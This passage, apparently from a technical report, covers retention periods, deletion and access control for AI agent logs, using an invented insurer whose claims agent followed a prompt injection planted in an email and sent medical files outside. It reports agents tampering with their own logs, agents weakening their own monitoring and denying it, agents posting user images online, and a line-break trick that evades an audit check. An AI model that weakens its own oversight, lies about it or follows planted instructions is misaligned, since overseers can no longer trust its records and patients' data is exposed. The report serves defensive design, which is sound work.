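| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment cards | At least 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | Industry standard |
| CNIL recommendation (2021) | Organisations in France | Six months to one year, or longer with a justification | Advice |
| German law on the Federal Office for Information Security | Log data from federal systems | Up to 18 months, with restricted access after three | Law |

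Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation using the system. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) guide, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for the regulated products in Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028. Older guides give August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems.

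The insurer's claims agent is probably not a high-risk system, though software that sets health insurance prices would be. Even for a high-risk system, the Act requires records of events that help identify risks and monitor operation. It does not plainly require a copy of every prompt, so a company can keep event metadata for six months or more and delete most content sooner.

After a major espionage campaign, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) required US federal agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, but full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. Those copies are the memorandum's closest equivalent to class 4. The distinction was not consistent, however, because the logs to be kept for 30 months included the bodies of web requests and responses.

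The rule proved too demanding. Federal News Network (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the rule's top logging level. Vought (2026) rescinded the rule on 22 May 2026 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, criticising "the retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports an analyst's fear that the change could do harm.

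The replacement is not entirely clear about its minimum. One appendix requires logs to be searchable for six months, but another requires only three months at the "Advanced" level. Both require logs to be retrievable for a year. Agencies must reach the Advanced level within 320 days of a technical guide, which Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) dates to August 2026.

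Agencies also can't assume they may delete everything after that year. Vought notes that separate records schedules still apply, and MeriTalk reports that the National Archives set a retention period of up to 30 months for cybersecurity event logs.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security may store log data from federal systems for up to 18 months to protect them against malware. Software analyses the data, and the office must pseudonymise them where this can be automated. Once data are more than three months old, access requires concrete findings that malware has affected federal systems. Unlike a single cut-off date, this rule lets investigators of slow attacks consult old records without opening those records to routine searches.

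None of these authorities derives its retention period from measured delays and harms. The periods of 154 and 406 days from the first calculation fall within the table's range, but that does not confirm either, because the calculation used invented inputs.

### Reducing records as they age

The insurer does not have to keep or delete each record whole. It can remove the most sensitive fields first. With the periods from the first calculation, record 8 would change as follows:

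| Age of record 8 | What remains |
|---|---|
| Up to 154 days | Message text, encrypted attachment, outside address, size, permission rule and the field "address used before: no" |
| 154 to 406 days | A keyed code for the address, size, permission rule and the same field |
| Over 406 days | One message in the hourly total of 38 sent outside |

If the insurer kept both content and metadata for 406 days, the expected harm would be about $450,000 a year. Removing the content at 154 days would reduce this to about $173,000, but investigators would lack the content in about 6% of cases. They would still have the metadata in nearly all of those cases.

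As with pseudonyms, software has to compute derived fields before it removes the originals. The insurer also needs a way to use warnings that arrive late. If another insurer identifies the thief's address after eight months, the investigator can ask the service that holds the key to compute the code for that address and search the old metadata for it. This search finds only exact matches.

An agent's memory makes it harder to decide how long to keep records. An attacker might plant a sentence that the agent saves in January and acts on in October. By then, a log that keeps records for 154 days would contain the harmful action but not its origin. By analogy with the Board's rule for signing keys, the insurer could keep a record of each memory's source for as long as the agent keeps the memory, plus one ordinary retention period. The same applies to the agent's standing instructions, because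 a change to them can have effects for years.

The retention period also needs a clear starting point. If it starts with each event, the first records of a long session can be deleted while the session is still running. Some of the coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied lasted more than a day. That hardly matters if logs are kept for 154 days, but it could matter if they are kept for a week. Starting the period when the session ends avoids the problem, provided the software closes idle sessions.

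### Keeping flagged records longer

When an alarm goes off, the insurer should immediately exempt all of the task's records from deletion. Exempting only record 8 would preserve the outgoing message, but the email in record 3 would still expire.

Keeping flagged tasks longer adds little to the store if few tasks are flagged. With 154-day retention, the insurer's content store holds about 422,000 records. If software flags one task in 1,000 and the insurer keeps those for three years, the store grows by about 2,600 records, or 0.6%. If the software flags half of the tasks that later turn out to matter, the insurer would save about half of the investigations that ordinary deletion would spoil.

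The other half remain lost. Slow attacks often stay hidden because nothing triggered an alert, so flagging can't fully replace a longer retention period. Dismissed alerts should also be kept somewhat longer, because an alert that looks trivial may turn out to be the start of a ransomware attack. Mandiant found that attackers who gain entry through a minor infection often pass their access to a second group, and that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. For dismissed alerts, the metadata and the reason for the dismissal will usually be enough.

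Each flag needs an expiry date. At one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, the insurer would wrongly flag about 800 tasks a year, and each might contain a customer's letter. An analyst who clears a task should also restore its normal deletion date. Otherwise, the insurer will keep records longest for people who were wrongly flagged.

### Backups and the destruction of keys

Deleting a record from the live log does not remove it from backups. If the insurer deletes content after 154 days but keeps each backup for 90, the last copy survives for 244 days. In the model, this increases the expected harm by 58% if the backups are as easy to steal as the log. Restoring an old backup can also bring back deleted records.

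Shortening the life of backups creates a different danger. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups systematically destroy backups so that victims can't recover. Companies therefore use backups that nobody, including their own administrators, can change or delete for a fixed period. These backups protect evidence from attackers, but they also prevent the insurer from deleting an individual email until that period ends.

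Encryption can resolve this conflict. If the insurer seals content as described earlier, it can delete the content by destroying the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in unchangeable backups. A tamper-evident log also stays intact if its hashes cover the encrypted text.

How precisely the insurer can delete depends on how much each key covers. With one key per day, it can delete a day's content at once but can't remove one customer's letter alone. With one key per task, it can delete a single task, and with one key per message, it can delete a single message. A typical key takes up 32 bytes, so a million keys a year need only 32 megabytes.

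Destroying a key does not work if another copy survives. But the key service needs backups, because accidentally losing a key destroys the evidence it protects. If those backups last seven days, the real retention period is 161 days instead of 154. The insurer should state the longer figure in its policy. It should also delete the encrypted text when the backups expire, in case someone copied a key or later breaks the encryption.

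Destroying the insurer's keys does not erase copies that left the encrypted store as readable text. Copies in an analyst's spreadsheet, a search index or a monitoring vendor's database must each be deleted separately. The model provider's retention terms determine how long it keeps its own copy.

An attacker who can destroy keys can erase the evidence of an intrusion in seconds. The highest level of the new US federal logging model requires two-stage approval before an agency retires logs. The insurer could let keys be destroyed automatically on the scheduled date without approval, but require two people's approval and a delay of a few days to destroy them earlier.

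### Legal holds and the order against OpenAI

A legal hold suspends deletion because the records may matter in a court case. In the United States, a company's duty to preserve records can begin before anyone sues, once the company should reasonably expect a lawsuit. A court can penalise a company that lets relevant records expire after that point. Article 17(3)(e) of the EU's GDPR limits a person's right to have data erased where a company needs the data for legal claims.

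The best-known legal hold on AI logs came from a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of whether it had reproduced their articles, and they feared that users who had asked for paywalled text would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

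OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. It still had to keep the logs it had already set apart, and the publishers could require it to keep preserving logs from certain accounts. Its systems held up to 30 days of deleted chats before the order and could hold up to 166 days of them by the end. Users who deleted a chat in May could not have known from OpenAI's usual retention period that it would still exist in autumn.

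Nobody could say in advance which chats contained the publishers' articles, and deleted evidence could not be recovered. But the order covered an enormous number of conversations unrelated to journalism. In November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld this in January 2026. The eventual use of a sample suggests that preserving a large random sample from the start might have served much of the publishers' purpose while exposing far fewer conversations. However, it would not have preserved every chat by a particular user whom the publishers later wanted to examine.

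A court can therefore require a company to keep logs past the date it promised to delete them. The preservation order against OpenAI did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. Deleting content early, or never storing it, protects it from future lawsuits and theft, but also eliminates evidence that might help the company or the people who sue it.

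If the three patients sued the insurer over the theft, a sensible legal hold would cover the ten records, the matching entries in the medical database, and the agent's instructions and permission rules at the time. The insurer could exempt a single key from destruction if each task had its own, but with one key per day it would have to keep the content of all 3,200 tasks from that day. The insurer should assign someone to manage the hold, set a review date, and let only the people working on the case read the preserved content. When the case ends, every record past its normal retention date should expire immediately and automatically.

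## Who may read each class

A legal hold keeps the three patients' medical files in the insurer's log until the case ends. Unless the insurer also restricts who can open them, anyone with access to the log can read them until then. The simplest logging systems have only a single "log access" permission.

A flaw in an AWS toolkit for building agents shows why permission to read a whole log is too coarse. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, two versions of the toolkit wrote users' raw prompts and the agents' complete responses into trace fields on every call. Anyone with access to the ordinary logs could then read the prompts and responses, although nobody had decided to allow this, because their permission covered whatever the log contained.

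### Six separate rights

| Right | What it allows | Why it needs its own permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding records that match a condition | Repeated searches can reveal text that the searcher may not open |
| Read | Opening one record | The reader learns everything in it |
| Export | Copying records out of the system | The copy escapes deletion dates and later access checks |
| Identify | Turning a code such as 7f3a into a name | It undoes pseudonymisation |
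| Write | Adding records | A false record can incriminate someone |
| Delete | Removing records or destroying their keys | It can erase evidence |

With five classes, these six rights make 30 permissions, and a single "log access" setting may grant most of them at once.

An analyst who may search class 5 can recover a password even if the search shows only the number of matches. The analyst searches for a password that starts with "a", then "b", and so on until there is a match, and then moves to the next character. A random password of 20 characters, drawn from the 94 printable ones, takes at most 94 × 20 = 1,880 searches to recover. The insurer should therefore treat searching content as reading it, and let analysts search freely only in class 2 fields, including derived ones such as "address used before: no".

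Anthropic's business products separate export from other access, and only the Primary Owner, the top administrator, can export an organisation's data in bulk. An access key for reviewing conversations can cover either one organisation or every organisation under the same parent. The narrower key is the better default, because anyone who steals a key gains all the access it grants.

### What each reader needs

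| Reader | Task | Classes | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Sort alarms | 2; 3 for records tied to an alarm | Search, read |
| Incident investigator | Establish cause and extent | 2 to 4 within the case; 5 item by item | Search, read, identify; export with approval |
| Developer | Repair faults | 1 and 2; redacted class 4 for one failed task | Search, read |
| Privacy officer | Check access, answer requests | Records of access; samples of any class | Read, identify |
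| Manager | Plan staffing and budgets | 1 | Read |
| Monitoring vendor | Store and search telemetry | 1 and 2; the rest only in encrypted form | Search |
| Regulator | Check compliance | Whatever the legal request covers | Receives an export |
| Person recorded | See their own data | Their own data in any class | Receives a copy |
| AI monitor | Detect attacks | 2 to 5, as records arrive | Read; write alerts |

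The investigator does not need to read all of class 5. The insurer can identify and warn the three patients whose files the thief took by using only the policy number and file references in record 6. Someone may have to read the diagnoses to judge how much harm the theft could do, but a company doctor could do that instead of the investigator. Developers can often avoid reading content too, by reproducing a fault with an invented insurance claim.

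Outside vendors differ in how much they see. OpenAI lists two firms, TaskUs and Accenture, that work partly from the Philippines to help moderate content from its API. They may receive samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged, and the moderation platform keeps these samples only during review. Support firms get only the data that a customer chooses to share in a support case.

Companies that host traces usually hold much more. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that their product is a searchable store of full prompts, responses and tool inputs. According to the post, one of them, LangSmith, keeps ordinary traces for 14 days and traces with user feedback for 400. Anyone who can click "thumbs down" on an answer can therefore cause a trace to be kept 386 days longer, probably without knowing it. An insurer that uses such a service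 should treat the right to leave feedback as a right to change retention.

Regulators and the people in the log should receive prepared copies instead of accounts on the system. Under the GDPR, a patient can ask for a copy of their own data, but the copy must not infringe other people's rights. Record 6 contains three patients' diagnoses, so the insurer has to remove the other two before it sends a patient their own. A regulator may request all three and will also want evidence that the insurer has left nothing out. A tamper-evident log, described below, can provide some of that evidence.

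### Opening one email, step by step

Rules based only on roles would let every investigator read every case. *Attribute rules* add conditions about the reader, the record and the time. Let *u* be the reader, *a* the right requested, *r* the record, *k* an open case and *t* the current time. The insurer's software grants the request if

*a* ∈ *P*(role(*u*), *C*(*r*)), *u* ∈ team(*k*), *r* ∈ scope(*k*), *t* < *t*ₑ and *v* ≠ *u*,

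where *P* lists the rights that a role has over a class, *C*(*r*) is the record's class, *t*ₑ is the time at which access expires, and *v* is the person who approved the request. For the customer's email in record 3, the process would go like this:

1. Software flags record 8 from its class 2 fields and opens a case that covers only this trace.
2. An investigator joins the case and asks to read record 3, giving the reason "look for a planted instruction".
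3. The software checks the investigator's role, membership of the case team and device.
4. A second person sees the reason and the scope, and approves or refuses. This person does not see the email, because otherwise every approval would add a reader.
5. The key service opens record 3 for four hours.
6. The system records the reading. When the case closes, all remaining access ends.

Tying access to a case greatly reduces what a stolen account exposes. An analyst with standing access could read all of the roughly 422,000 records in the insurer's content store. If analysts can read only the tasks in open cases, and the software raises 800 false alarms a year that each open one task for two days, only about four tasks are readable at any moment.

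This protection fails if a thief with the analyst's password can open new cases, which is the main reason to require a second person's approval. The approver should not be the handler's manager, who may want the information, or anyone who reports to the investigator.

A second approval adds little protection if the approver agrees to everything. Pirch and colleagues warn of such "approval fatigue" among users who grant permissions to agents, and people who approve access to logs could tire in the same way. Requiring a signature would not solve this. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone's key signed an action and proving that the person understood it, and they consider the latter an open problem. The insurer can test its approvers by occasionally submitting requests they should refuse, such as one for a record outside the case.

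### When approval takes too long

Security staff object that waiting for approval gives an attacker time to act. Some attacks are too fast for any approval, but at that speed only automatic blocking helps. The theft at the insurer took 19 seconds, so nobody could have read the email in time to stop it, even without needing approval.

Approval matters in the minutes and hours after an alarm, but most urgent steps then don't require reading content. Using metadata alone, the insurer can cancel the database token, block the outside address and pause the agent. It can also suspend the account behind code 7f3a without learning whose it is, if the service that holds the key passes the order on.

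Finding the planted instruction requires reading the email, but pausing the agent until someone approves access delays its work. At 412 tasks an hour, a 15-minute wait delays about 103 tasks. That seems tolerable once or twice a year, but not at every false alarm. The wait could also be much longer when the office is empty, which is 76% of the week if it works 40 hours, so the insurer needs either an approver on call or a way to proceed without one.

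*Emergency access* lets the investigator open the record immediately. The insurer could apply these conditions:

- The investigator states the emergency and the case before reading.
- The system alerts the privacy officer and the usual approver at once.
- Access covers only records in the case, expires after an hour and excludes export.
- Someone outside the security team reviews the reading on the next working day.

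If a large share of readings goes through the emergency route, either the ordinary route is too slow or staff are avoiding it.

Recent incidents give only indirect evidence of how much delay matters. In a study described below, attackers tested some stolen credentials within hours, which leaves time for a 15-minute approval. When an attacker broke into OpenAI's analytics supplier, OpenAI received the affected data 16 days after the supplier discovered the breach. An approval would add little to a delay that long. Neither case shows how much delay approvals cause in practice, so the insurer should time a few drills, including one at night.

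### A record of every reading

The system should log each use of an access right, recording the reader, the right, the record, the case, the approver, the time and whether the request succeeded. It should also log refused requests, because several in a row may be the first sign that an employee is trying to read records out of curiosity. Search terms need more protection than the other fields and belong in class 4, because a search for "Moreau" and "alcohol" reveals a suspicion about a person even if it finds nothing.

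Someone has to review these entries, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", as Anthropic puts it. Suppose an analyst makes ten improper readings a year. If the privacy officer checks a random 5% of all readings, the chance of examining at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89%, though the officer must still recognise the reading as improper.

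Organisations should keep access records longer than the content they concern, since people often discover misuse late. Anthropic keeps the events in its activity feed for six years, no matter how short a retention period the customer sets for conversations. The people in the log also have an interest in these records. In the *Pankki S* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why an organisation consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so.

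### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that follows a planted instruction to steal files could follow another to remove the evidence. Pirch and colleagues tested this on four open-source assistants (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). An attacker who could only send messages to the assistant was able to tamper with the log files of every assistant except Nanobot, and to read other users' sessions on all four. Most such agents write their log to a plain text file that a tool or an add-on can overwrite.

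The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if one attempt worked, so the results show which attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they would succeed. When they ran IronClaw with GPT-5.5 instead of their usual model, the attack failed to read other sessions within their budget. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be unwise to let a log's safety depend on which model the agent uses.

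OpenClaw's built-in security audit was also easy to evade. It detected a risky programming command only when the command and its brackets were on the same line, so an attacker could hide the command with a line break.

According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two internal agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour, and that one of them denied doing so.

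Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime be able to write to the log, and that the log be kept in storage that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. The insurer would therefore run the logger as a separate program, preferably on another machine, and give the agent's tools an account with no permissions on the log. The agent doesn't need to read the log either. If it has to remember earlier work, the insurer can give it a separate memory.

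Even then, the agent influences the log's contents because its own text goes into it. The agent's reply in record 9 omits the outgoing message shown in record 8, the runtime's entry for the mail tool. Investigators should therefore trust the runtime's entries over the agent's account of what it did.

### Deleting content from a hash chain

The hash chain described earlier makes any later change to an entry visible, which seems to rule out deletion. If the hash of record 3 covers the customer's email and the insurer deletes the email after 154 days, nobody can recompute the hash, so an auditor can't tell lawful deletion from tampering.

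A *salted commitment* solves the problem. The logger draws a long random number *s*ᵢ, the salt, for each piece of content *m*ᵢ and computes

*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(*s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ).

It then puts this commitment into the chain together with the metadata *d*ᵢ, in place of the content itself:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *d*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ).

For record 3, the process is as follows:

1. The logger stores *d*₃, *c*₃ and *h*₃ in the chain. The email and its salt go into the content store.
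2. While the email exists, an auditor can recompute *c*₃ from the email and the salt, and then *h*₃. If both match, nobody has changed the email since the logger wrote it.
3. After 154 days, the insurer deletes the email and the salt. It adds a new entry to the chain: "content of record 3 deleted on schedule".
4. An auditor can still compute *h*₃ from the stored *c*₃, so the whole chain verifies.

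Anyone could guess a short text from its plain hash, but the salt prevents this. Once the insurer has deleted a salt of 256 random bits, a guesser would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each guess, which is impossible in practice. The insurer must also delete the salt from its backups.

If the insurer deletes the salt and the customer later produces a copy of the email, the insurer can no longer prove that the text is the same. Where a dispute seems likely, the insurer can keep the salt in the case file after deleting the email. An exact copy would then still match *c*₃, but a short or predictable text could again be guessed.

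Metadata expires too. The outside address in record 8 should be deleted after 154 days while the message size stays, so the address needs its own salt and commitment. Once all the metadata from a period has expired, the insurer can delete the old entries and keep only their last hash as the starting point for the remaining entries.

The deletion entries matter as much as the commitments, because without them an attacker could destroy an email and claim it was a routine deletion. An auditor should check that each missing text has a deletion entry and that the entry's date fits the schedule, which would reveal an email deleted too early, for example after three days.

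A chain can't show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. An attacker can also rewrite the newest entries until an outsider holds a later hash. If the insurer sends its latest hash to an outsider on the hour, an attacker has about 45 minutes after record 9 to rewrite the record of the theft. Sending the hash every minute cuts this to less than a minute and requires only 46 kilobytes of hashes a day.

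### AI systems as log readers

Companies increasingly use language models to read logs, since no human team could read hundreds of thousands of tasks. A model's output can reveal log content to people who aren't allowed to see it. The model can also follow instructions contained in the logs. The hidden instruction in record 3 was addressed to the claims agent, but the model that analyses the log receives the same text.

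Opening a log can be dangerous even when no second model is involved. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a flaw in OpenAI's log viewer that displayed AI outputs unsafely. An attacker could plant an instruction in a source that an agent read, and data would leak when the developer opened the conversation log. The firm that screens bug reports for OpenAI at first dismissed the finding, but OpenAI confirmed it after publication. A viewer for agent logs should show plain text and load no external content.

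An AI system with both private data and an internet connection can expose that data, as a related incident shows. In *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, Mills (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure of 25 September that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but the company found 53 cases in which agents had posted images that users had uploaded. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026), OpenAI strips names, contact details and metadata from user data before training. This makes images harder to trace but does not stop agents from posting them, which blocking outgoing connections would have prevented.

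An AI that reads logs should have no tools for sending anything out, a narrow set of permitted outputs and no memory carried over between cases. The access record should name both the model and the person who started it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

Encrypted fields need protection from AI readers as well. Some providers return a model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, and developers may assume these blocks are safe to publish. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that let weaker models recover reasoning, API keys and passwords from these blocks. Researchers found thousands of private items in public logs. A company should classify an encrypted field by what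 it might contain, even if the company can't read it.

AI readers can also fail during an incident. According to a ZURB newsletter, the model-hosting company Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack with other companies' hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on an open-weight model of its own. The insurer should install and test such a model before an incident, which would also keep the stolen files and credentials on its own machines.

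### Leaks and misuse

In some of the largest exposures of AI logs, the database or storage had no effective access control. In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz examined the public web addresses of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a database that required no login. One table held over a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chats and API keys in plain text. Anyone who found the database could run any command on it, so an intruder could have altered the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the exposure promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) also covered the exposure.

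A login and a private network would have prevented this. Roles, cases and approvals offer no protection if a reader can reach the database without going through the software that enforces them. Encrypting the content and storing the keys elsewhere would have limited the damage, because an intruder would have found only metadata and unreadable text.

Logs need access controls even when they are kept only briefly. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* reports that Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot and image apps, exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs with prompts and access tokens. The database held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines for connected devices had listed it since mid-February 2025, and the leak was discovered on 22 April. An attacker who copied the database every two days could have collected about two months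 of logs.

Unlocked storage remains a problem. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that business documents were also exposed. Nobody has confirmed any malicious access, but that is reassuring only if the storage kept a complete access record. Without one, a company can't tell whether anyone found the files and copied them.

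The breach at Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, exposed a less sensitive class of data. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces it to a fraudulent text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a dataset. The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers of some API users and a few ChatGPT users, but no prompts, passwords or keys. OpenAI warned those affected about phishing and stopped using Mixpanel.

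The attacker took class 3 data from a vendor that could have done most of its work with class 2, since counting visits to a website doesn't require names. If OpenAI had sent codes instead of names and kept the key, the dataset would have been far less useful for phishing. A separate export right with a second approval might also have stopped the attacker, depending on whose access the attacker gained through the text message.

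The people who run a system can also misuse its logs. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos tested for this between July and November 2026 by sending about two million prompts with fake secrets to AI services. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI models offered the lowest price and logged the requests customers sent. One person in France tried to log in as an administrator by typing in the passwords from two prompts. No approval system would have stopped these sellers, because they controlled the machines. Customers can protect themselves only by choosing providers carefully and removing credentials from prompts before sending them.

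Dragos also found outside attackers stealing prompts at three providers, none of which had noticed. At one, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests at the point of entry, before rules about stored logs apply. At the other two, some of the stolen prompts were sent with a request for zero data retention.

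An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. One link was posted in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had complained to the provider, giving only the first eight characters of the link, and the staff may have been investigating that complaint. But they could have had the whole link only if someone had kept the prompt.

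The insurer can plant fake secrets in its log along with the invented customers. A single attempt to log in with a fake database token from class 5 would show that somebody had read a record they had no reason to open.

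## A complete retention and access matrix, tested on an incident

A *retention and access matrix* is a table that sets out, for each class of record and each purpose, how long a company keeps the record, who may read it and on what conditions. The closest published example for AI services is a table in the API documentation of OpenAI. It has 28 rows, one for each endpoint, which is an address that accepts one kind of request. Four of the rows, shortened, are:

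| Endpoint | Used for training | Abuse monitoring logs | Application state | ZDR available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | No | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Agents | No | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Conversations | No | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Moderations | No | None | None | Yes |

Customers can look up in OpenAI's table which kinds of data the company stores, for how long, and whether zero data retention is available. Only 13 of the 28 endpoints offer it, and the one for agents does not. The table's short entries can mislead. The entry for the Responses endpoint is "None" with exceptions, but according to a note below the table, OpenAI stores responses for at least 30 days by default.

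The table has no column for readers or approval. It covers purpose only by separating training, abuse monitoring and application state. OpenAI explains human review in the surrounding text, so a customer has to combine the two to find out who might read a prompt.

Other published policies fill some of these gaps. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, only the owner of a top-level group can view events from the group's agent sessions. Microsoft's template *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* sets retention periods from 90 days for traces to five years for incident reports, and requires a log entry for each deletion. A policy at the University of Denver limits log access to staff who need it and requires an audit at least every quarter. None of these policies specifies both how long to keep each class of data and who may read it.

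### The insurer's matrix

All the values below are illustrative. Class 5 takes up three rows because its contents need different periods.

| Class | Security purpose | Period | Later reduced form | Readers | Approval | Deletion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aggregates | Notice unusual totals | 3 years | Monthly totals | Managers, developers, analysts | None | Automatic expiry |
| 2. Event metadata | Detect thefts, follow a task | 406 days | Hourly totals | Analysts, developers | Role only | Automatic expiry |
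| 3. Identifying metadata | Find the account, recipient and policy | 154 days | Keyed codes | Analysts after an alarm, investigators | Open case | Replace with code, destroy salt |
| 4. Content | Find planted instructions | 154 days | Source of each tool input, references to originals | AI monitor on arrival, investigators | Second person | Destroy key and salt |
| 5. Copies of medical files | Establish what left | 30 days | Coded file references and versions | AI monitor, investigator or company doctor | Second person, for each item | Destroy key and salt |
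| 5. Other health data | As for class 4 | 154 days | As for class 4 | As above | As above | Destroy key and salt |
| 5. Credentials | None | Not stored | Type and keyed hash | Nobody | Not applicable | Redact before storage, cancel if exposed |

The reasons for the periods are:

- *Aggregates* reveal almost nothing about anyone, and three years is long enough to compare seasons.
- *Event metadata and content* have the periods from the first calculation in the section on retention. The period for content also falls within the 90–180 days that Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends for searchable logs. That range covers all AI logs, though, and so gives little support for a period specific to letters.
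- *Identifying metadata* expire with the content because investigators mostly need names and text together. The codes that replace them last as long as the rest of the metadata.
- *Copies of medical files* can go early because the originals stay in the medical database. Thirty days gives staff time to check that each reference points to the right file and version.
- *Other health data* include letters about injuries and anything the agent wrote after reading a medical file. No other system may hold these texts, so they get the longer period but the stricter access rules.
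- *Credentials* are useless to an investigator once their hash shows which one the agent used. AWS lists credentials in reasoning text among common logging mistakes.

Content serves a purpose when it arrives as well as later, because metadata alone may be poor at detecting attacks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 4,402 agent sessions, some with manipulated tool inputs or outputs. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used tool names, a code for the inputs and the length of the response scored about 0.64. With the text of inputs and responses, they scored at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

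The gap may be smaller for the insurer because Zavrak's metadata had no field like "address used before: no". The normal sessions also came from eight models and the attacked ones from only one, so a detector that read the text may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Still, the result is a good reason to let the monitor read content before the logger seals it.

### Choosing the reduced forms

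The column for reduced forms matters as much as the retention periods, because a bad reduction can destroy evidence without protecting anyone. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on invented customer data. They planted faults in three workflows, such as a filter that selected the wrong customer's records, and produced 15 versions of each trace. A diagnostic program read a version and proposed a repair, and the researchers ran the repaired workflow and checked its output. Another program tried to identify the customer from the same version.

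| Version of the trace | Failed runs repaired, of 190 | Customers identified, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns redact emails and other identifiers | 120 | 225 |
| Comparison facts, such as "no record belongs to the requested customer" | 190 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that stay the same within one run | 190 | 0 |

Redaction did badly on both measures because it removed the fields the diagnostic program needed to compare and left encoded email addresses in notifications. The zeros are less impressive than they look because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the identifying program searched for. The repair results are more useful to the insurer, since they suggest that software should compare records while it still has the originals, then store the answers.

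The matrix does this for class 4. Before the logger seals record 8, a program searches everything the agent had received for the outside address. It writes "address found in record 3, not in the handler's request" to class 2. A second comparison records which retrieved medical files match the attachment. *Clawed and Dangerous (2026)* proposes a similar audit entry, with hashes in place of raw inputs and outputs. The insurer should use keyed hashes rather than plain ones.

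### Discovery on day 2, day 45 and day 200

Suppose no alarm flagged the theft when it happened. The insurer might then learn of it on day 2, when an analyst notices the outgoing message; on day 45, when the thief writes to demand money; or on day 200, when a patient finds a diagnosis online. The demand for money is plausible because attackers themselves informed the victim in 14% of the cases that Mandiant investigated. If an alarm had flagged the theft, the insurer would have exempted the task from deletion, and an investigator could still read nearly everything on any of the three dates.

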